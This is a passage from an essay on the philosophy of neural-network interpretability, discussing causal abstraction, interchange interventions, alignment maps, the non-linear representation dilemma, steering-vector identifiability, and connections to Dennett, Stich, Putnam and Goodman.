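The mixture gets a "yes", as the algorithm predicts, though neither input does by itself. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In this network it is 100 percent for both variables, across all 256 pairs of inputs. When interventions on a network and on a simpler algorithm have matching effects like this, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

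The claim that h₁ alone carries B₁, for example, fails the test. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is already 0, so replacing it with the 0 it has on (1, 1, 0, 1) changes nothing. The network still outputs "no", but making the same replacement for B₁ in the algorithm gives "yes".

### Alignment maps

Networks that learn from data are rarely this tidy. In 2024 Geiger and other co-authors could not find groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on a version of the same task. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to directions instead of neurons.

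A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-describes a layer's activations. A researcher intervenes on a variable in three steps.

1. Compute φ(*h*) for the layer's activation vector *h*.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with the ones from another input.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get an ordinary activation vector, and let the network continue from there.

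Researchers usually find φ by training it until the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's. In most published work φ is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

A second example from Geiger and colleagues shows what can happen without the requirement. Its circuit has two intermediate units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. The circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches.

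An alignment map can still find B₂ in it. Let φ keep D₁ as its first coordinate and set its second to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The answer is "yes" exactly when B₁ = B₂, so comparing the answer with B₁ recovers B₂.

| | D₁, D₂ | After φ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| First coordinate swapped in | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |

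The one-step circuit therefore passes the same test as the two-step network for this and every other pair of inputs. But the swap works only because the inverse of φ changes D₂, the answer itself, from "no" to "yes". Someone who thinks they are changing a record of whether the first pair matches is overwriting the answer. The circuit meets the definition, though it is hard to believe that it carries out the two-step algorithm.

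### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one network pass interpretability's own tests. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network uses and where.

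Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs after the rest is deleted, and then work out what each of its neurons does. Others start from an algorithm and use interchange interventions to find neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches and found more than one result at every stage.

| Is this unique? | Result for the XOR network |
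|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | On average, 535.8 ways of assigning logic gates fit its activations |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried reach 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy |
| The location of an algorithm | The two algorithms have 159 perfect mappings between them |

Starting from circuits gives more than 45,000 explanations, but the test for them was fairly weak. The logic gates only had to fit the neurons' activations, and nobody checked them by swapping values, whereas the 159 mappings did pass interventional tests.

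Some of the rival explanations also barely differ from each other. For another network of the same size, the paper lists 56 formulas for XOR and reports that four passed the interchange test. Two of these, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's values counts as 1. The other two add a redundant step and also differ from each other only in notation. The test excluded the other 52 formulas but did not settle whether the network takes the redundant step or which of two neurons carries "A or B".

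As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging, because large language models also have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

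Nobody can enumerate all the explanations of a language model, so the study used small networks. The last few layers of the largest one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 working circuits. The paper concedes that large models might be different, but argues that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear with size.

### The theorem

These mappings assigned variables to whole neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied alignment maps with no limit on their complexity. They write in the abstract that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, but their theorem covers only algorithms that compute a given task and networks that solve that task, and it relies on five assumptions.

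- The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could in principle list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector would make the network clearly prefer that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
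- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map gives the network 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm. The result covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, including values that arise after other swaps, but not arbitrary values a researcher might insert.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training. The hand-built equality network doesn't satisfy it, because the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) produce the same activations.

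The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, and depends on there being far more real numbers than inputs.

1. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activation vectors that a layer ever produces. A single coordinate can take any real value, and the real numbers are not countable. So φ can give each of these vectors a different value on every coordinate.
2. Each coordinate now identifies the whole activation vector, and therefore the input. Any coordinate can serve as any variable of the algorithm, because someone who knows the input can work out the variable's value.
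3. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so nothing yet determines which activation vector the inverse of φ should turn it into.
4. The combination contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse of φ turns it into an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer.
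5. The supply of such vectors never runs out. If the network clearly prefers an answer at one point in activation space, it also prefers it at all nearby points, and there are uncountably many of those. No two combinations ever have to share a vector, so φ remains invertible.

Suppose a network that meets the assumptions solves the equality task. A researcher takes the coordinate for B₁ from (1, 1, 0, 1) and the others from (1, 0, 1, 1). The algorithm answers "yes" for this combination, so whoever constructs the map assigns it an activation vector at which the network also answers "yes". They do the same for every other combination, so the map stores all of the algorithm's answers. Putnam similarly had to know a program's steps before he could assign them to the states of a rock.

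Chalmers had warned that requiring a system to match an algorithm's separate components adds no constraint if a component can correspond to an arbitrary pattern across the whole system. The theorem is a precise version of that warning for neural networks.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store only a limited number of digits.

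### What the maps can fit

Unlike the theorem, the experiments include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps. These maps are non-linear but always have an inverse.

The first experiment used the equality task again, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99 percent of questions correctly. With linear maps, the two-step algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, which undermined the linear maps' apparent evidence that the network does its comparing early on. The most complex maps also reached more than 80 percent on an untrained network.

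Every kind of map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first item to an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. Interchange intervention accuracy stayed around 50 percent, roughly chance, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When the researchers trained the map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it could not get above 55 percent, even on its training data. The map had apparently memorised the smaller set and lacked the capacity to memorise the larger one.

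The network had not completely lost information about the first item, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs gave identical activations. But it had pushed together inputs that agree on whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on this were about 20 times closer than the closest two that disagreed, compared with about a twofold difference among the raw inputs. The failure therefore reflects something the network does with its inputs. If learnable maps were always this limited, the theorem would matter much less in practice.

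The results on language models are less reassuring. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm with 100 percent accuracy to untrained Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also fitted it, though not perfectly, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The maps had probably learned to do the task themselves.

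The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The fit of a linear map improved roughly as the model did, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly from before training until the end. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, however, so they too may have learned part of the task. The non-linear map also failed on the untrained model when the test used new names, which matters if mappings are judged by their predictions in new cases.

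In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each of two networks used because they had trained the networks to use them. The task was to answer "yes" if the items match within both the first and second pairs, or within both the second and third pairs. An equivalent algorithm checks that the second pair matches and that at least one of the others does. One network was trained to keep the intermediate results of the first algorithm in particular neurons, and the other to do the same for the second. Linear maps fitted the correct algorithm perfectly, and the incorrect one about 75 percent of the time in one network and 65 percent in the other. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms nearly perfectly in both networks.

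This result is strong evidence that a perfect score with a flexible map does not identify the algorithm a network uses. It is weaker evidence in favor of linear maps, because the training had put each intermediate result in its own group of neurons, where a linear map was bound to find it. A network that had learned to store the results differently might have given another outcome.

### Which maps to allow

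Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, almost any algorithm fits the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say they know of no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

There is a reasonable motivation for requiring linearity. Layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so later layers can easily use information stored along directions. Geiger and colleagues similarly defend neuroscientists, who often make the same assumption about brains. The coordinates that define linearity come from the network's own weights and neurons, so requiring it is much less arbitrary than preferring labels that are short in English. This partly answers the objection that "linear" depends on a choice of coordinates, just as Williams showed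 that a theory that is simple in one language is complicated in another. Requiring linearity would also exclude the map used to find the two-step algorithm in the one-step circuit.

Some networks, however, store information non-linearly. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the list in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but nearly everyone has searched with linear methods. If researchers permit only linear maps, the success of those maps isn't evidence that networks store everything linearly.

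So linearity looks like a plausible hypothesis about how networks work rather than part of the definition of carrying out an algorithm. It also doesn't make explanations unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings under the even stricter requirement of using whole neurons.

Another option is to prefer simpler explanations. Researchers had earlier debated this for probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself instead of detecting what the network has learned. They proposed controls for memorisation and several measures of a probe's complexity, but never agreed on a measure. The complexity an alignment map needs does seem to depend on what the model has learned. As the 410-million-parameter model learned to complete the sentences, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient, presumably because the model was doing more of the computation itself. But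 complexity is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point at which a map becomes too complicated. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron, and report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. This would count against the construction in the theorem's proof, where a leftover coordinate in each layer carries the whole input and affects the answer. But it would also count against incomplete explanations that could still be correct, such as an algorithm that identifies only whether the first pair matches and leaves the rest of the computation unanalysed.

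Some philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states already represent something, so they would accept a map only if it picked out states that have the right contents for independent reasons. This is probably the most principled of the proposals, but it doesn't help researchers who want to use an algorithm to find out what a network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues think that a state's content depends at least partly on its role in the algorithm. If so, using content to choose the algorithm would be circular. A theory that bases content on training history would avoid this problem, but such theories have trouble distinguishing a state that means "horse" from one that means "horse or cow at night".

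### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a serious problem. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some alignment map, and they are inclined to allow any map. A network that meets the theorem's assumptions would then implement every algorithm for its task. They find this tolerable because someone who has the map can use it to control the network, producing any effect the algorithm predicts and changing one variable without changing the others.

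Geiger and colleagues think the theorem threatens the assumption that a true claim about implementation must also be a good explanation. Most people feel that the one-step circuit does not really use the two-step algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this feeling is about explanation. Researchers almost always want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help them make those predictions.

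The paper slightly overstates how hard the maps are to find when it says that reversible neural networks with several layers could not learn them. These networks failed mainly on the algorithm that copies the first item, and they learned nearly perfect maps for most of the others.

The position is consistent, but it means the word "implements" conveys very little. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, then reporting that it implements the two-step algorithm adds nothing to reporting that it solves the task and is large enough. Interpretability researchers who publish an algorithm mean to rule out others, so they are making the explanatory claim and still need a reason to prefer one map.

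That reason can't simply be the best fit. Suppose a network matches the two-step algorithm except that it treats one unmatched pair as a match, and so gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair. But a slightly longer algorithm with the exception built in fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the intermediate state is not an error. This is the same choice as the one between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict better in general, or that the larger system may treat departures from that algorithm as errors to correct.

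### When two interpretations are the same

Rival explanations are a smaller problem if many of them are the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" should count as one interpretation of XOR, because any network that fits one fits the other once we exchange 0 and 1.

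The paper uses this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what that interpretation is. The researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if its own variant is more similar only about half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if its own variant is always more similar.

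To test the scores, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers turned each program into 100 networks with different designs and weights. Pairs of networks built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. The method detected that some programs are more alike than others without using any description of them.

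The next test used other sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models complete such sentences in one way and Pythia models in another. Sun and Toneva found average scores of 0.73 or more within each family and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family share a design and training data, which could also make their activations similar. The experiment with the six programs is better evidence because the designs varied.

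The method measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it relies on the same assumption of linearity. The definition also needs some restriction on maps. Without one, any network that met the theorem's assumptions for two algorithms would implement both, so algorithms for the same task would have nearly the same implementations and almost all would count as equivalent.

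Even a perfect test of equivalence would not determine how to interpret a model. It could only show that a small model and a large one work in the same way, so that researchers who had interpreted the small one would not have to interpret the large one.

### Comparison with Stich's mappings

Stich argued that the ordinary mapping from beliefs to propositions is one of countless possible mappings, and the proofs and experiments support a similar conclusion about mappings from networks to algorithms. A good reply to Stich was that the more drastic rivals, such as Wrenn's recipe with 1 + 1 = 2, are useless for predicting what a person will do. This reply works less well against the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. Those maps are also contrived, but they correctly predict what a network will do after someone swaps its internal values, at least for inputs like those they were trained on.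 Causal tests of this kind were supposed to distinguish a real explanation from an arbitrary reading.

In other ways the new results are narrower than Stich's. All the algorithms in the theorem have the same inputs and outputs as the network, and differ only in the steps between them. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. An interchange intervention gives the same result whether the inputs to the equality network stand for faces or for arrows, so passing the test does nothing to exclude Putnam's shuffle.

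Stich's rival mappings also differ in which beliefs they make true, whereas the choice between rival algorithms often doesn't affect truth. When the one-step circuit receives (1, 0, 1, 1), D₂ is 0, which is correct if it represents the final answer. The second coordinate of the alignment map is 1, which is correct if it represents whether the second pair matches. The choice of algorithm affects truth only when a network makes a mistake. For example, a state that treats an unmatched pair as a match is false under the simple algorithm but true under the one with the exception built in.

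## Whether success in prediction and control is enough

The flexible maps of 2025 correctly predicted the effects of interventions, but few people would accept them as accounts of how a network works. An engineer might not care. If a label helps her predict when a chatbot will refuse a request, and make it refuse more or less often, perhaps that is all it takes for the label to be correct. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent move towards "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters try to improve measurable results instead of explaining a model's behaviour from its internals. Two philosophical ideas support this attitude: useful patterns are real, and explaining something means knowing what would change it.

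### Patterns that save bits

Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in some data is real if describing the data by the pattern takes fewer bits than listing them one by one. The description may contain errors, as long as they are few enough for its user to tolerate. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Five cells that are on can form a "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks the gliders instead of the individual cells can predict what will happen with far less work, and will go wrong only when something gets in a glider's way. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the same sense. People predict one another very efficiently by ascribing beliefs and desires, which would not work without a pattern to exploit.

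The horse detector fired on 100 of 1,000 pictures, 90 of horses and 10 of cows at night. Suppose someone who has the pictures wants to record which ones made it fire. A plain list takes one bit per picture. A label replaces the list with a rule and some exceptions. Let each word of the rule take 20 bits, enough to pick one word from a dictionary of about a million, and let each exception take 10 bits, enough to pick one picture out of 1,000.

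| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Horse or cow at night" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| "Horse", with the exceptions listed | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| "Horse", with 1 percent errors | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Both labels save a lot of bits, so both describe a real pattern. Using the longer label takes slightly fewer bits if the record has to be perfect, while using "horse" takes far fewer if 1 percent errors are acceptable.

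Dennett accepted that two people can make different trade-offs between brevity and accuracy, ascribe different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions. He held that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really has. His standard therefore does not select a single useful mapping, though it excludes useless ones such as Wrenn's recipe with 1 + 1 = 2, which needs a list of all the states it covers.

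The number of bits also depends on which words the language has. In a language with the word "horsecow" for horses and cows at night, a perfect record would take only 20 bits. This matters less as the data grow, because an English speaker can define "horsecow" once, in a fixed number of bits, while the exceptions to "horse" keep accumulating. With enough pictures, the label without exceptions always gives the shorter perfect record. But that label makes error impossible, which was the original objection to it. Calling the unit a horse detector that makes mistakes requires allowing some errors in the record, and counting bits doesn't determine how many.

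### Knowing what would change

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent one. For this reason, many philosophers think that explanation requires more than prediction. In a 2003 book, James Woodward developed the interventionist view that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it. Someone with such an explanation can say what would have happened if things had been different and could, in principle, change the outcome. Geiger and colleagues adopt this view and treat explanations that cite a computation as one kind of causal explanation.

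Interventionism suits interpretability research because researchers can intervene on a neural network more freely than on a brain. It also explains why a working probe is not enough. Joshi and colleagues mention cases in which a probe reads a property accurately, but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Such a probe may still be a good indicator, like a barometer, which predicts the weather without affecting it.

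On the interventionist view, explaining a network just means answering questions about what would happen if it were changed, so a label that leads to the right answers leaves nothing unexplained. The success that matters here is the researcher's, whereas success semantics tied a belief's content to the success of the believer's actions. But the interventionist standard is easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues concede that even the contrived maps in Sutter's theorem meet it, so interventionism needs some addition to favour one map over another.

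### Different steering vectors, same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many other vectors would have the same effect as a given steering vector. If they are right, making a model's text more formal by adding a vector doesn't show that this vector is "the formality direction", even though successful steering might seem to identify a direction better than an algorithm's fit does.

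Their main proof uses an approximation that holds for small changes. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Let J be the matrix that records how much each score changes when each number in the activation vector changes slightly. Adding α*v* to the activations then changes the scores by about αJ*v*. If there is some other direction *v*₀ for which J*v*₀ = 0, then

J(*v* + *v*₀) = J*v* + J*v*₀ = J*v*

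and the two vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. For example, suppose an activation vector has three numbers and the scores depend only on the first two. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then change the scores equally, although they point 66 degrees apart. So do (2, 1, 6), (2, 1, 7) and infinitely many others.

The proof needs a *v*₀ with no effect, and it is unclear how often one exists. A typical J has about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee one. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many because a model's outputs vary along relatively few dimensions, but their argument concerns directions with very small effects rather than none. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and *v*₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt. It is safer to conclude that many vectors are probably almost equivalent for small changes on similar prompts.

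Even where the proof applies, it does little to undermine the label. All the equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, (2, 1, 0) in the example, and differ only in a part that has no effect. A researcher could choose the shortest. "Formality" might be a good label for all of them, so the proof is more about which vector to label than which label to give it.

The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, the researchers computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and an informal message. They then mixed in a random perpendicular vector and generated text with the original and altered vectors. A program scored the text from 0 to 1 based on marker words and stylistic features such as sentence length. With ten random vectors per trait, the average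 difference in scores was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered small.

The researchers also steered with the perpendicular vector alone. According to the paper's conference abstract, such vectors achieved 95 to 100 percent of the original effect. This result fits the proof badly, even though it looks like support, because a direction that doesn't affect the output can be added to a steering vector without changing its effect but should achieve nothing by itself. Moreover, by the paper's rough estimate, only 20 to 25 percent of a random perpendicular vector has no effect on the output.

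A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. If a text scores 0.90 with one vector and 0.89 with the other, the ratio is 99 percent, even if the text would also have scored 0.90 without steering. Computing the same ratio for unsteered text would test this explanation. Without this control, the experiment shows that this scoring method does not distinguish the vectors, but it is only weak evidence that a random direction makes text formal.

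Venkatesh and Kurapath also discuss four assumptions under which researchers could recover a particular vector.

| Assumption | How it helps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Traits vary independently | Statistical methods can separate their directions | Formal writing also tends to be polite |
| The true vector has few nonzero numbers | Researchers can look for the sparsest vector with the right effect | The measurements must meet a strict condition that they generally don't |
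| The trait is the same across different settings | Researchers can discard whatever works in only some of them | This narrows the choice without guaranteeing a single answer |
| Vectors in successive layers correspond | A candidate has to fit several layers | Some ambiguity may remain |

The abstract presents all four as ways to restore identifiability, but the appendix is more cautious about the last two, independence and sparsity. They can yield a unique answer, up to scaling and the order of the traits, but they are assumptions about how the network stores traits, and successful steering is not evidence for them. Two researchers with different assumptions could each find a unique vector and disagree about which one it was.

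### Whether the label does any work

Even if researchers found the right causal structure, they could replace the label on each part with a number and predict the network's behaviour just as well. Stich similarly argued in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that a scientific theory of the mind should not mention content.

On this syntactic theory of the mind, a psychologist maps a person's brain states to abstract formulas so that causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas. For example, a state mapped to "P" and a state mapped to "if P then Q" might together cause a state mapped to "Q". The psychologist can use this rule without knowing what P is about. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) explains that the psychologist assigns a formula to a state by its causal role, including its links to stimuli and behaviour, not by anything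 visible in the state itself.

One of Stich's reasons comes from Putnam. Two people could be exact physical duplicates even though one lives among lakes of water and the other among lakes of XYZ. Their beliefs would be about different liquids, but they would move in the same ways. Stich concluded that a theory that explains their movements should not use a property that distinguishes them. Neural networks make this case much more realistic, because anyone can copy the weights of a horse detector and run the copy somewhere else. If the animals there only look like horses, the activations will be the same, whatever we say they are about.

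His other reason is that content groups together states that behave differently. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would a sighted person. By ordinary standards the two beliefs have the same content. But the sighted person would also form the belief on seeing the cat, which Keller could never do. A law about everyone who believes that there is a fat cat in the room would leave out this difference, which a description of causal roles would include.

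Stich's argument still relies on a mapping, because the syntactic theory maps brain states to formulas. He required only that some suitable mapping exist for each person, and the rival algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found suggest that there may be many such mappings. Stich also noted that he was writing about psychology before neural network models became popular, and that his account would not fit them comfortably.

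Frances Egan agreed that the core laws of computational psychology should not mention content, but she thought content was useful for connecting computational theories to psychologists' questions. A computational theory describes a mechanism mathematically, while psychologists want to know how people see objects or recognise faces. Stich quotes her as saying that a semantic interpretation "forms a bridge" between the two. In later work she has called it an "intentional gloss". For the horse detector, the mathematics would specify which numbers a layer computes from the pixels, and the gloss would explain why computing those numbers counts as recognising horses. In an environment with different animals, the same mathematics would need a different gloss.

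Stich replied that content of this kind may escape his old objections. He had described a woman, based on a real case, whose memory gradually failed. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knew what death was, or whether she was dead. Stich thinks we would stop saying that she believed McKinley was assassinated, because the everyday content of a belief depends on the person's other beliefs. But a scientist modelling her vision would interpret her visual states as before, since they would still track the same things.

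Egan also argued that other branches of psychology do invoke beliefs and desires, and Stich agreed. In 1983 Stich had assumed that all serious psychology would become computational, but it did not. Research on reasoning errors and on autism has flourished while apparently relying on everyday talk of beliefs and desires. Stich finds this puzzling because he still considers such talk vague and dependent on context, but he no longer concludes that content has no place in science.

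This dispute suggests a test for labels. One researcher would get a complete causal model of an image network with its parts numbered, and another would get the same model with its parts labeled. The test is whether the second researcher can predict anything that the first cannot.

When the exact pixels of a picture are available, labelling a model's units adds nothing to prediction, because running the model already gives every activation and output. Labels help when the pixels aren't available. If somebody is going to photograph a horse on a beach tomorrow, the model can't be run on that picture yet, but a researcher who knows that unit 17 fires for horses can predict that it will fire. Many of the predictions people care about are like this. The designers of a car, for example, want to know whether it will brake for a child, and nobody can describe every possible child in pixels.

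So labels contribute to prediction by connecting the network to the world. The test even rules out a shuffled label, such as "submarine" for unit 17, as long as the researcher keeps the rule that a unit fires when a picture shows what its label names. A defender of the shuffled label could change that rule too, just as Quine's rival linguist changed the translation of "is the same as", but this would only recover the predictions that the ordinary label already gives.

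However, the researcher with the labels has used only a correlation between horses and firing. Like the forester reading tree rings, she does not need to think that the unit represents anything. To support the stronger claim, she would need a prediction that depends on treating some firings as mistakes.

### New inputs and further training

Geiger and colleagues give the best answer to both objections in their reply to Sutter's theorem. They argue that a mapping has explanatory value when it helps predict behaviour on new inputs and after further training, and this applies to feature labels too.

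They illustrate this with a child who can solve the task with two pairs, using shapes in one pair and faces in the other. If she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, we would conclude that the relevant mental state represents at most a limited kind of sameness, such as having the same facial expression. Testing new inputs can therefore help us decide what a state represents, as well as which algorithm is being used.

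For this to work in a network, arrows have to affect the same internal states as faces did. The map in the proof of Sutter's theorem gives no reason to expect that, because whoever constructs it has to settle each combination of values separately. In the experiments, too, a non-linear map that fitted an untrained language model failed on new names. Geiger and colleagues expect a mapping to predict better if its vehicles are "native" to how the system works.

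Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and others, who located causal variables in language models with linear maps and used them to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. An altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, which doesn't affect the comparison. Geiger and colleagues report that, roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used, and that locating the variables helped to predict this where other methods could perform poorly. This is good evidence that some mappings are more than summaries of past tests. But the experiment tested where variables are located in a model and whether the model will answer correctly, so it doesn't show that only one interpretation of those variables would have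 worked.

Further training can distinguish between mappings even when behaviour is the same. In the task with pairs, the two-step circuit has separate units for whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂). The one-step circuit has a unit for whether the first pair matches (D₁) and another for the final answer (D₂). With a suitable alignment map, both circuits fit the two-step algorithm perfectly. Suppose researchers freeze both circuits and add to each an output unit that fires if a weighted sum of the two intermediate units exceeds a threshold. They then try to train this unit to report whether the second pair matches.

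| First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | New unit should fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |

In the two-step circuit, the new unit only has to copy B₂. In the one-step circuit, it has to fire for (1, 1) and (0, 0) but not for (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* + *b* and 0 must both be greater than *t*, so their sum, *a* + *b*, must exceed 2*t*. But *a* and *b* must each be at most *t*, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed 2*t*. No weights and threshold meet both conditions, so someone who believed that the one-step circuit already kept a usable record of the second pair would wrongly expect this training to succeed.

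Geiger and colleagues also suggest why simple algorithms might predict well. There is evidence that people and networks generalise as though they favoured short descriptions, and that in some networks a general method gradually replaces memorised answers during training. If that is common, the brevity Dennett valued is a clue to how a network works as well as a convenience for researchers. But this is an empirical tendency, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

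### The next case

A weakness of any argument from new inputs is that nobody has tested them yet. Suppose researchers have given the imaginary year neuron every year from 1901 to 2026, and it fired on exactly the leap years. Countless labels fit these results perfectly, including deliberately gerrymandered ones.

| Input | Did the unit fire? | Leap year | Leap year up to 2026, odd year afterwards | Leap year up to 2028, odd year afterwards |
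|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| 2026 | no | no | no | no |
| 2027 | not yet tested | no | yes | no |
| 2028 | not yet tested | yes | no | yes |
| 2029 | not yet tested | no | yes | yes |

If the unit stays silent on 2027 and fires on 2028, one of the gerrymandered labels is wrong, but the other still has the same perfect record as "leap year". Someone can always define a label that switches just after the latest test. Successful prediction can therefore rule out a rival after the fact, but we can't tell from past success which of the surviving labels to trust next.

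This is Goodman's problem about "green" and "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We can't reject the gerrymandered labels just because they mention a date, since someone who grew up with a single word for "leap year up to 2028, odd year afterwards" would need to mention a date to define "leap year". Goodman's answer was to rely on words that people have often used in successful predictions. That comes close to the cultural accident that Stich complained about, although a habit that has survived many chances to fail has more to recommend it than an untested one.

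Nobody can examine future emeralds today, but a researcher can already test a network on the next 10,000 years and inspect its weights. If the weights compute whether a number is divisible by four and nothing in them makes an exception after 2028, the gerrymandered label has no mechanism behind it. However, an odd boundary is more plausible in a network than in an emerald. A language model's training text ends at some date and contains much less about the years after it. A unit might therefore behave differently for those years, so a short, natural label deserves less trust at the edge of the training data.

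Goodman's problem is no worse for feature labels than for other scientific claims, and chemists can predict the colour of the next emerald without solving it. But some rivals to a label always make the same predictions as the label itself. Every leap year has 366 days, so no future year could favour "leap year" over "year with 366 days". Nor could any experiment distinguish an ordinary mapping from Putnam's shuffled one if we reinterpret everything else to match. Solving the problem of induction would not help us choose between such rivals.

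### Stricter standards

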